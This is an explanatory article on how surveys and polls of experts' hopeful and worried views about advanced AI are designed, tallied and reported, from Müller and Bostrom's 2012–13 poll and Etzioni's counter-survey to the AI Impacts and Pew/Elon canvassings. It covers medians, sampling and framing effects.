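# Surveys and Tallies of Hopeful and Concerned Views on Advanced AI

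## What these tallies count and how they are made

Since about 2012, researchers, pollsters, newspapers and campaign groups have counted how many experts expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be good or bad for humanity. A tally may come from a questionnaire completed by thousands of researchers, an audience poll at a public event, or a journalist's list of five well-known names. The counters sort people into camps such as "hopeful", "concerned" or "sceptical", and the press then reports the size of each camp as the opinion of "the experts".

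Accurate reports of the same survey can sound hopeful or alarming, depending on which results they include. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Even among the hopeful majority, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

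### Ten invented respondents

As a small example, suppose ten researchers each divide 100% probability between good outcomes and an extinction-level outcome, which means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They give the extinction-level outcome 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 80%, and assign the rest to good outcomes.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, or the midpoint of the middle two if there is an even number of answers. Here it is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, which here is 17.3%. The two respondents who answered 50% and 80% account for three quarters of the sum. If the most worried of the ten had answered 20% instead of 80%, the mean would drop to 11.3%, but the median would still be 5%.

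A net optimist gives more probability to good outcomes than to bad ones, and a net pessimist does the reverse. Of the ten respondents, eight are net optimists, one is a net pessimist, and one, at exactly 50%, is neither.

| What the pollster computes | Result | A headline that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of net optimists | 8 in 10 | "Eight in ten AI researchers expect a good outcome" |
| Median | 5% | "Typical AI researcher sees a 5% risk of catastrophe" |
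| Mean | 17.3% | "AI researchers put risk of catastrophe at one in six, on average" |
| Share giving at least 10% | 4 in 10 | "Four in ten AI researchers see a 10% risk of catastrophe or worse odds" |
| Share giving more than zero | 8 in 10 | "Eight in ten AI researchers see a risk of catastrophe" |

The first and last headlines give the same number but are opposite in tone, and six of the ten people are counted in both. Small changes in wording also affect the tally. One respondent answered exactly 10%, so three in ten gave "more than 10%" but four in ten gave "at least 10%". People tend to give round numbers, so this can easily affect real surveys, and Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same results.

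Real answers are lopsided in much the same way. When AI Impacts asked directly about an extinction-level outcome in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, figures that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes for comparison with its own. The popular science site IFLScience reported the 5% as the "mean prediction", which is less than a third of the actual mean. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks, but someone who wants a single probability from the whole group and regards each respondent as equally likely to be right has reason to prefer the mean.

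### Four ways of sorting people

The simplest method is to let people choose their own label. In 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end". According to Grace and colleagues' summary, 20% called themselves extremely optimistic, 52% somewhat optimistic, 15% somewhat pessimistic and 2% extremely pessimistic. Anyone can answer such a question in a few seconds, and the pollster does not have to interpret the reply. But the result is a count of moods, so of the ten invented researchers, the one at 20% and the one at 1% could both honestly tick "somewhat optimistic".

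AI Impacts instead asks respondents to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This method can record both hope and fear in the same person, and 64% of respondents in 2023 gave some probability to both extremes. Analysts sort respondents into camps only afterwards, by adding up the probabilities, so nobody has to call themselves a net optimist. The drawback is that everyone must give a number. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet put a question about AI and the end of humanity to 50 researchers and experts in 2026, three mathematics professors at Chalmers, in Gothenburg, answered 60–80%, and others thought the risk low. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, another group replied that far too little is known for any estimate. An average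 cannot include that last answer, though it may well be the most considered one.

A third party can also sort people by their public statements. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* groups five people under one heading but concedes that they "do not agree on the odds". One of them, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Another, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declines to give a percentage and argues that everyone dies if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. A survey respondent who gave Hinton's 10% and put the rest on good outcomes would be a net optimist. Such lists can include prominent people who might never fill in a questionnaire, but they can't show what proportion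 of people hold a view, because nobody has counted the people left off. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, wrote that collections of quotations can establish that worry is no longer a fringe view but leave open "how many total names are there".

The remaining method is to ask people to sign a text. In May 2023, many of the best-known figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reproduces the statement. The number of signatures measures how many people were willing to put their names to that sentence, not how likely each of them thinks extinction is. Readers also can't tell whether someone whose name is missing refused, hesitated or never received the text.

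### Who gets into the count

With any of these methods, the result depends on whose answers are counted. A sampling frame is the list from which a pollster chooses people to invite. For AI Impacts in 2023, it consisted of researchers who had published at five large conferences or in one journal, so anyone who had published only elsewhere was left out. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list omitted the main conferences on AI and ethics. Other frames define expertise differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously over several rounds and revise their answers after seeing their peers' reasoning. Of its 272 experts, 269 qualified through at least two years of work on AI risk. They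 are a different population from the experts in the AI Impacts surveys, who qualified by publishing AI research.

The response rate is the share of those invited who answer. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the AI Impacts survey of late 2024 received 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, or 10%. A low rate distorts a result only when those who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. This distortion is called non-response bias. Suppose the two invented researchers at 0% think the subject is silly and delete the invitation. Among the eight who remain, the median rises to 7.5%, the mean to 21.6%, and half now give at least 10%. If the two most worried stay away instead, the response rate is still 80%, but the median is 3.5%, the mean is 5.4%, and every respondent is a net optimist.

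Some people decline surveys for reasons related to their opinions, and others for unrelated reasons. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the 2023 questions and declined because many of them took what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she does not generally answer strangers who email her asking for more work, though she suspected that busy senior people drop out more often than junior ones. The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Dietterich feared an alarmist slant, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

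Respondents in a self-selected sample volunteer rather than being drawn from a sampling frame. For example, before a Harvard event on AI and existential risk, audience members gave an extinction-level outcome a mean probability of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2% on a similar question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection and partly to differences in wording, answer format and date. The audience figure describes only the people at that event and can't safely be extended to a larger group.

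A tally can also change when opinion hasn't, because the wording, answer options or order of the questions can affect people's answers. This is called a framing effect. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme example from earlier research, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave far lower estimates.

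A composition effect is a change in a tally that comes from asking different people. Suppose the pollster returns to the ten invented researchers a year later, finds every view unchanged, and adds five newcomers from another conference who all answer 20%. The median rises from 5 to 20%, and the share giving at least 10% rises from 40 to 60%. The mean barely changes, at 18.2%, and the share of net optimists rises from 80 to 87%. A journalist could report growing alarm or growing optimism, although nobody has changed their mind. AI Impacts faced this risk when it expanded its survey from two publication venues in 2022 to six in 2023. Grace and colleagues checked for it by separately examining the 2023 respondents from the two original venues, whose opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

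### Good on balance, the worst case, and the pace

Much of the confusion about hopeful and worried experts comes from treating three questions as one: whether the outcome will be good on balance, how likely the worst case is, and whether development should slow down. Suppose a researcher expects a good outcome but also sees a 20% chance of losing everything. Nobody could work out from those two answers whether she thinks development should slow down.

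Tallies differ in what they count as the worst case. People in the field use "P(doom)" informally to mean a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, but what counts as doom varies with the speaker. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), described the median view in the AI Impacts survey as something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The survey question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which people could survive. Other definitions are far milder. The Delphi study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that panel's 10% a few lines below Hinton's 10%, but Hinton was talking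 about the death of every human being, while a million deaths would be about one person in eight thousand.

Views on pace depend on how much difference speed would make, which neither of the other questions covers. A researcher who puts the chance of the worst case at 5% and believes a delay would lower it to 1% has a strong reason to want the delay, while one who puts it at 50% and thinks speed won't change the odds has no such reason. Grace similarly noted that people who are nearly certain of disaster may not support safety research, because they think the situation is hopeless. People can also want a slowdown because of jobs or misinformation, without considering extinction.

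In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, asking separately about AI's long-run effect on humanity and the pace of development. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected a very good or fairly good effect, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. Almost 40% wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems. Since only 29% expected a negative effect, at least around a tenth of the sample favoured slowing down without expecting things to go badly. The sample is small, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. But the 2023 AI Impacts survey had a similar result, with about a third of respondents preferring slower progress although two thirds were net optimists.

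Tallies of views on the pace of AI development can also combine different positions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour "slowing or stopping" frontier development, but that total does not show how many want a halt. Signatures are even harder to interpret as views on pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as NDTV notes, and their companies went on building more capable systems.

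## The 2012–13 poll of four expert groups and the 2016 counter-survey

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes one of the earliest attempts to get AI experts to put probabilities on good and bad outcomes. The two philosophers, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. The pooled answers gave a 31% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be "bad" or "extremely bad". In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published another survey, under a headline denying that experts see superintelligent AI as a threat. He had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, so his results do not contradict the earlier ones.

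In 1973 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, reported a poll that had asked 67 British and American computer scientists a cruder version of the danger question. According to his summary, which Müller and Bostrom quote, about half the respondents called the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

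### The four groups

Müller and Bostrom's first group, PT-AI, consisted of the 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller had organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Most of them did no technical work, and many doubted claims of easy progress. They received the questionnaire in November 2012, and 43 replied.

The second group, AGI, took its name from artificial general intelligence, the goal of building machines with general rather than task-specific abilities. Its 111 members had attended two conferences on the subject in Oxford in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom announced the poll at the meeting and ran it about ten days later, and 72 people replied.

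Müller and Bostrom recruited the other two groups from outside their own conferences. EETN, the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, admits only published researchers. Müller and Bostrom couldn't get its members' individual addresses, so in April 2013 they wrote to a mailing list of about 250 people, of whom 26 replied. For the TOP100 group, they took the 100 most cited AI authors from Microsoft Academic Search in May 2013 and replaced those who had died with living authors. These were mostly technical researchers, older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States. Twenty-nine replied.

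Everyone received up to two reminders. The invitation named both organisers and mentioned that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. People in the PT-AI and AGI groups knew the senders from the conferences, but Müller and Bostrom assume that most people in the other two groups did not. They think the response rates, which ranged from 10 to 65%, reflect this difference. Anyone who belonged to two groups received one invitation but was counted in both, so the 170 replies may include a few people twice.

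### The five-outcome question

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is less demanding than the AI Impacts definition, which covers every task. The survey told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and asked: "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, a format that AI Impacts reused from 2016 onwards. Müller and Bostrom described the worst outcome as "existential catastrophe". The table gives each group's mean probabilities.

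| Group | Replies (response rate) | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Sum of the two bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 21% |
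| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% | 31% |

The pooled 31% is an average of probabilities, not the share of experts who expected a bad outcome. The overall response rate is also 31%, by coincidence. A mean of 18% for existential catastrophe could come from 18 people in 100 who are certain of it and 82 who rule it out, or from 100 people who all answer 18%. The title of *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015), on the security company Sophos' news site, apparently presents that 18% as a share of people.

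The figure is also conditional on HLMI arriving, which some respondents doubted. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely, 28 respondents ticked "never", but they still had to divide 100% among the consequences. If someone gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever existing and, if it does, a 20% chance of a bad result, the poll records 20%, although their overall probability of a bad result from HLMI is 10%. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page of respondents' remarks, the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke complained that the question forces non-believers to assume something they reject, which makes the answers hard to interpret. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected that respondents had nothing to compare the impact with. A world with HLMI might be bad and still be better than the same world without it.

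Müller and Bostrom present these answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", although the question mentions only HLMI. Respondents may well have had superintelligence in mind, because the preceding question was about how soon it would follow HLMI. But a machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person is far less capable than one that greatly surpasses everybody, and some respondents may have been thinking mainly about jobs.

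### How the pooling produces 31%

The PT-AI and AGI groups were the more worried ones, and they were also much more likely to reply. They received 36% of the invitations and supplied 68% of the replies. The AGI group alone accounts for 42% of the replies. To get the pooled figure, multiply each group's mean by its number of replies, add the four products and divide by 170:

(43 × 35 + 72 × 36 + 26 × 19 + 29 × 21) / 170 = 30.6

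Other ways of combining the same answers give different results. The first row of the table below is the published result, and the other rows are calculated from the rounded group means.

| How the groups count | Bad or extremely bad | Extremely bad alone |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply equally, as published | 31% | 18% |
| Every group equally | 28% | 14% |
| Groups in proportion to invitations | 25% | 12% |
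| PT-AI and AGI only | 36% | 22% |
| EETN and TOP100 only | 20% | 7% |

The probability of an existential catastrophe is thus about three times as high in one pair of groups as in the other. None of the rows gives the correct figure for "AI experts", because the four groups together are not a sample of any population. Weighting by invitations corrects for the uneven response rates, but it treats the answers of 26 Greek researchers as representative of the 250 who were invited.

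Müller and Bostrom note the gap and describe it as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. That description fits PT-AI, but elsewhere in the article they write that the vast majority of AGI participants do technical work. The two more worried groups had also both attended the organisers' conferences, so an interest in the long-term future of AI could explain the gap equally well. The AGI group was not gloomier in every respect, since it gave good outcomes a probability of 53%, compared with 41% in PT-AI. It also put more than half of its probability on the two extreme outcomes, compared with 28% in TOP100.

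In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) criticised the make-up of the sample, noting that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts and that specialists in general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it early. He put the same question about dates to 200 authors from two large AI conferences. Their median year for an even chance of HLMI was 2061, compared with 2040 in the earlier poll. Readers of a news article who answered his questionnaire gave a median of 2039, so the 2012–13 experts' dates were closer to those of interested members of the public than to those of conference authors. Walsh did not ask whether HLMI would be good or bad, so his results do not show that the 31% was too high.

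Summaries of the poll often misidentify the group a figure belongs to. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) introduces it as a survey of "the world's top-cited living AI scientists", a description that fits the 29. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2040 as the most cited authors' median year for an even chance of HLMI, but that is the pooled figure, and the article reporting the poll gives 2050 for this group. The organisers' own publications also differ. The results page on the PT-AI website shows impact figures that add up to 110%, while Bostrom's book prints rescaled medians instead of means, according to the online guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. The guide also quotes Bostrom's warning in the book that small samples, selection biases and the unreliability of subjective opinion "do not let us draw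 any strong conclusion".

### The people who did not answer

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would ignore the questionnaire. Their letter to the most cited authors asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research and a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, wrote that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire".

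To test the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond. They left out the AGI group because it seemed biased in the opposite direction, and EETN because they could not tell which members had replied. Three of the 28 responded. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group had, by both the mean and the median. The one from PT-AI gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI that was 9 years before the group's mean but 55 years after its median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry, though they add that the sample is too small for a confident judgment.

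The check is even weaker as a test of the 31%. Twenty-five of the 28 did not respond, and people who share Dreyfus's view are the least likely to be persuaded by a personal email. Müller and Bostrom also report the comparison only for dates, so readers cannot tell whether the nonrespondents were more or less worried about the outcome. The same person may also answer one poll and skip another. Thomas Dietterich, who declined the 2023 AI Impacts survey because of its slant, answered this one and commented that he saw little incentive for anyone to build HLMI with broad freedom to act.

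### Etzioni's single question

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, suspected that leading researchers held different views from the pooled sample. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years. Eighty replied, a response rate of 41%. According to Walsh, they included Geoffrey Hinton and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. This sample of eminent AI researchers was larger than the TOP100 group and had a higher response rate.

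The questionnaire had one question, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces. After giving Bostrom's definition of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field), Etzioni asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The fellows could choose from four answers, none of which mentions harm or benefit.

| Answer | Fellows | Share | Could someone who ticked this see superintelligence as a threat? |
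|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% | Yes |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Never | 20 | 25% | No, because they think it will not exist |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016 as "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". The subtitle added that, among those who should really know, "few believe AI is a threat to humanity". He argued that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that reasoning, 92.5% of the fellows (the 67.5% plus the 25%) count as unworried.

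The answer options do not support this. Only the 20 fellows who chose "never" took a position on whether superintelligence threatens humanity. Any number of the other 60 might have feared it, so Etzioni's data are compatible with any share of worried fellows from 0 to 75%.

### The reply from Dafoe and Russell

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and a prominent voice on the dangers of advanced AI, was one of the 54 fellows who had answered "in more than 25 years". He had also answered the 2012–13 poll, where he commented that AI would be harder to manage and control than engineered biological systems and that it was time for the field "to grow up". He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that Etzioni had completely misconstrued Russell's answer.

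They add that Etzioni's rule would also count Bostrom, who wrote the best-known book on the danger of superintelligence, as someone who sees no threat. *Superintelligence* does not depend on superintelligence arriving early, and Bostrom wrote there that the experts' median forecasts put too little probability on late arrival.

Dafoe and Russell also argue that the two surveys agree about timing. Twenty-five years from March 2016 is 2041. The pooled respondents of 2012–13 gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2040, the most cited authors gave it an even chance by 2050, and superintelligence would come later. Most people with those views would have ticked "in more than 25 years", as most of Etzioni's fellows did. The Future of Humanity Institute wrote in a note that a more detailed analysis by Dafoe and Russell also found the results similar, though Dafoe was a research associate at the institute,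 where Bostrom worked. Walsh, who had no such tie, also saw a resemblance, but thought Etzioni's question was too ambiguous and his answer options too coarse for firm conclusions.

Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of the TOP100 respondents gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. This fits the group's mean of 21%, but with 29 respondents, "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. They also say that Bostrom surveyed the 100 most cited researchers, but only 29 of the 100 invited responded.

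They also suggest that Etzioni could just as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They meant this as a criticism of his method, but the survey doesn't support their headline either. Although 75% of the fellows picked a period rather than "never", the form had no box for "possibly" or "I don't know". A fellow who thought superintelligence 60% likely, some time after 2041, would have had to tick "in more than 25 years" along with those who were sure of it.

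Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that he and his critics agreed on the need to assess claims about AI risk with data. He wrote that his article had "offered unique data on this topic". He did not address the objection that he had not asked the fellows about risk.

Etzioni could have made a better case from Müller and Bostrom's own table. The most cited authors put the chance of existential catastrophe at 8%, less than half the pooled figure, and the chance of good outcomes at 60%. Those results would have supported a headline saying that leading researchers are less worried than the pooled poll suggests, but not one saying that they see no threat, since few people would ignore an 8% chance of catastrophe.

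### "Not soon" and "not dangerous"

Etzioni treated answers about when superintelligence will arrive as answers about whether it is dangerous. Timing does affect how urgent the preparations are. If superintelligence is a century away, researchers can reasonably spend most of their effort on nearer problems, and later generations will know more about how to make it safe. But urgency also depends on how long the preparations would take, which Etzioni did not ask. Dafoe and Russell compare his reasoning to dismissing catastrophic climate change because the worst of it is decades away.

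Müller and Bostrom's results show that groups can largely agree on when HLMI will arrive and still differ considerably on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The PT-AI and TOP100 groups gave median years of 2048 and 2050 for an even chance of HLMI, and 2080 and 2070 for a 90% chance. Yet PT-AI, despite its later date for a 90% chance, put the probability of existential catastrophe at 18%, compared with TOP100's 8%.

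The blog Slate Star Codex noted in 2017 that popular accounts often conflate expecting AI soon with thinking it dangerous, although earlier research had found only a modest correlation between the two. In his comment on the 2012–13 poll, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, wrote that HLMI might arrive in 20 years or in 500, but that the date was "completely irrelevant" because people needed to worry about the impact instead.

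## The Pew and Elon University canvassings: hopeful or worried

In the summer of 2018 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, and Elon University asked technology experts whether AI would leave most people better off by 2030. Of those who chose an answer, 63% said it would and 37% said it would not. Respondents chose between these two answers, whereas those in Müller and Bostrom's poll estimated a probability and those in Etzioni's estimated a date. In four later rounds, held between December 2022 and February 2026, the organisers added a middle answer, and at most about a third of respondents in each round chose the hopeful one.

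### The 2018 question

Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, print the question in full. The question begins with a prediction that by 2030 people will depend even more on "networked artificial intelligence (AI) in complex digital systems". Two sentences beginning "Some say" follow, one predicting mostly positive results and the other "widespread difficulties". Respondents then choose which of two futures is more likely. In the first, AI will "enhance human capacities and empower them", so that most people are better off most of the time. In the second, AI will reduce human autonomy and agency so much that "most people will not be better off than the way things are today".

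The two futures are not exact opposites. "Not better off" includes people whose lives stay the same, so anyone who expected AI to make little difference had no accurate answer. Someone who expected people to have less autonomy but longer and richer lives also had to decide which part of the sentence mattered more. Twenty-five respondents chose neither future. The published percentages add up to 100, so they evidently exclude them.

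In a Fortune article titled *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*, Kelleher (2018) changed "not better off" to "worse". Elon University's *Elon's Imagining the Internet Center & Pew Research Center release new study* instead opens with the news that experts expect AI to make most people better off.

The date in the question also matters. Andrew McLaughlin, a former head of global public policy at Google, wrote that technologies like networked AI have "massive short-term benefits, along with long-term negatives" that may take decades to recognise. Someone with that view could honestly choose "better off" for 2030 and expect the opposite for 2060.

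### Whom the organisers invited

According to Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018), the organisers invited more than 10,000 "experts and members of the interested public" between 4 July and 6 August. They started with people identified in earlier studies of the internet's future, some of whom had made predictions about it in the early 1990s. They then added AI researchers, business leaders, officials, activists and academics in fields ranging from engineering to anthropology. In all, 985 people answered at least one question, and 979 answered the one about AI.

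The organisers describe the 979 respondents as technology pioneers, innovators, developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists. Kelleher calls them "AI experts", which is too narrow. Of the 519 who gave details about themselves, 33% were professors or teachers, 17% research scientists and 13% futurists or consultants. Only 8% were technology developers or administrators.

Pew and Elon call the canvassing "nonscientific". They did not draw a random sample, and they write that the results are "not projectable to any population" beyond the people who replied. They also encouraged invitees to pass the link on, so nobody can calculate an exact response rate. The main problem is that the invitation list, which the two organisations had built up over the years, does not represent any definable group of experts. Even if all 10,000 invitees had replied, the 63% would describe only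 the people on that list.

### Hopeful people with serious worries

Anderson and colleagues write that most of the experts, "regardless of whether they are optimistic or not", expressed concerns about AI's long-term effect on "the essential elements of being human". Their overview does not give the number of hopeful experts (the 63%) who did so, but "most" means more than half of all the experts. Even if everyone in the other 37% expressed concerns, at least 13 percentage points must have come from the hopeful group, or about a fifth of that group. The true share may be much higher, and it partly reflects the follow-up question, which asked everyone "What is your hope or fear?"

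In their written answers, even respondents who leaned towards hope expressed worries and degrees of confidence that the two-way choice could not record. Erik Brynjolfsson, then director of MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, thought it "more likely than not" that people would use AI to make the world better, but he also warned that AI could concentrate wealth and power and produce "even more horrifying weapons". Greg Shannon, a chief scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, put the ratio of better to worse at 4 to 1, falling to 2 to 1 in the long term.

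The worries also mostly differ in kind from those in the 2012–13 poll. Anderson and colleagues group them under loss of control over one's life, misuse of data, job losses, dependence on machines, and "mayhem", which covers autonomous weapons, cybercrime and propaganda. Some respondents foresaw great loss of life, but a person could share most of these fears and still think an extinction-level outcome very unlikely.

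### The later rounds

Pew and Elon published another round, on digital life in 2035, in June 2023. Elon then continued without Pew and renamed its research group the Imagining the Digital Future Center. Rainie and Anderson (2024) asked about AI's effects by 2040 in *A New Age of Enlightenment?*. The 2025 round was about "being human" in 2035, and Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The methodology for this report* gives its results. The 2026 round was about human resilience, and its results are in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*. The table shows the question in each round that comes closest to "hopeful or worried?"

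| Dates of the canvassing | Invited | Replied | What the question was about | Answers offered and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July–6 August 2018 | More than 10,000 | 979 | Whether AI will leave most people better off by 2030 | Better off 63%; not better off 37% |
| 27 December 2022–21 February 2023 | More than 10,000 | 305 | Own feelings about developments in digital technology by 2035 | More excited than concerned 18%; equally excited and concerned 42%; more concerned than excited 37%; neither excited nor concerned 2%; not much real change 2% |
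| 4 October–6 November 2023 | 2,000 | 328 (about 250 per question) | Own feelings about advances toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040 | 16% more excited; 39% equally excited and concerned; 37% more concerned; 7% neither |
| 27 December 2024–1 February 2025 | More than 2,000 | 301 (about 250–260 per question) | How AI will change "the essence of being human" over the next decade | Mostly for the better 16%; better and worse in fairly equal measure 50%; mostly for the worse 23%; little to no change 6%; don't know 5% |
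| 26 December 2025–12 February 2026 | More than 4,000 | 386 (about 330–360 per question) | How satisfied most people will be with AI's influence over their lives | Mostly satisfied 3%; more satisfied than dissatisfied 28%; equal 33%; more dissatisfied than satisfied 26%; mostly dissatisfied 6%; not sure 4% |

### What the middle option does

In 2018, respondents could avoid taking sides only by leaving both options blank, and fewer than 3% did so. When the organisers offered "equally excited and concerned" in the winter of 2022–23, 42% chose it, more than chose either side. A middle answer was also the most popular answer in every later round.

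A writer can add the people in the middle to either camp. Pew Research Center's *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes* (2023) introduces the experts' fears by adding the 42% in the middle to the 37% who were more concerned, for a total of 79%. It introduces their hopes by mentioning the same 42% alongside the 18% who were more excited, which would make 60%. Fortune (2023) reported that 79% of the experts "have concerns" and explained how the total was made up. It could have reported just as accurately that six in ten were excited.

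The worried side made up 37% in both 2018 and early 2023, while the hopeful side made up 63% in 2018 and 18% in early 2023. The middle option seems to have drawn almost entirely from the hopeful side. This is plausible, since many hopeful respondents in 2018 probably had serious worries too, but the figures can't prove it because the organisers also changed the subject, the wording and the mix of respondents. To isolate the effect of the middle option, they would have had to ask two random halves of the same sample one question and offer the option to only one half.

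### Why the rounds do not form a trend

The rounds are hard to compare over time because their subjects change. According to the list kept by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, the subjects have included ethical AI design, the metaverse and the future of democracy. Even so, Genetic Literacy Project's *What does the future of AI look like?* (2023) quotes a comment that compares the experts' fears that year with 20 years of earlier reports.

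Even the five questions in the table measure different things. In 2018 respondents predicted how other people would fare, while in 2023 they described their own feelings, first about digital technology in general and then about AGI. Someone can expect most people to be better off and still feel more concerned than excited.

The 2026 question measures hope and worry even less directly, because it asks experts to predict other people's satisfaction. In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) report fears that people will trust fluent AI systems too much and come to prefer companions "built to please". An expert with those fears might well predict that most people will be satisfied, and see that satisfaction as the problem. No degree of satisfaction fits the answer from Mikhail Samin, co-founder of the AI Governance and Safety Institute, who wrote,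 "I expect AI's likely impact on people to be that people stop existing."

The order of the questions also changed. In early 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* for that round, the organisers asked for the most beneficial changes and then the most harmful ones before asking how respondents felt overall. In 2025 the overall question came first. People who have just described both benefits and harms may be more inclined to choose the middle answer.

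The organisers also repeatedly changed the invitation list. In late 2023 they cut it from more than 10,000 people to 2,000, more than half of whom were new. They again added more than 1,000 people in 2025, and in 2026 they added 2,000, inviting "AI executives, researchers and critics" along with specialists in resilience. Some of the movement in the results could therefore come from changes in who responded, and the published totals do not separate returning respondents from newcomers.

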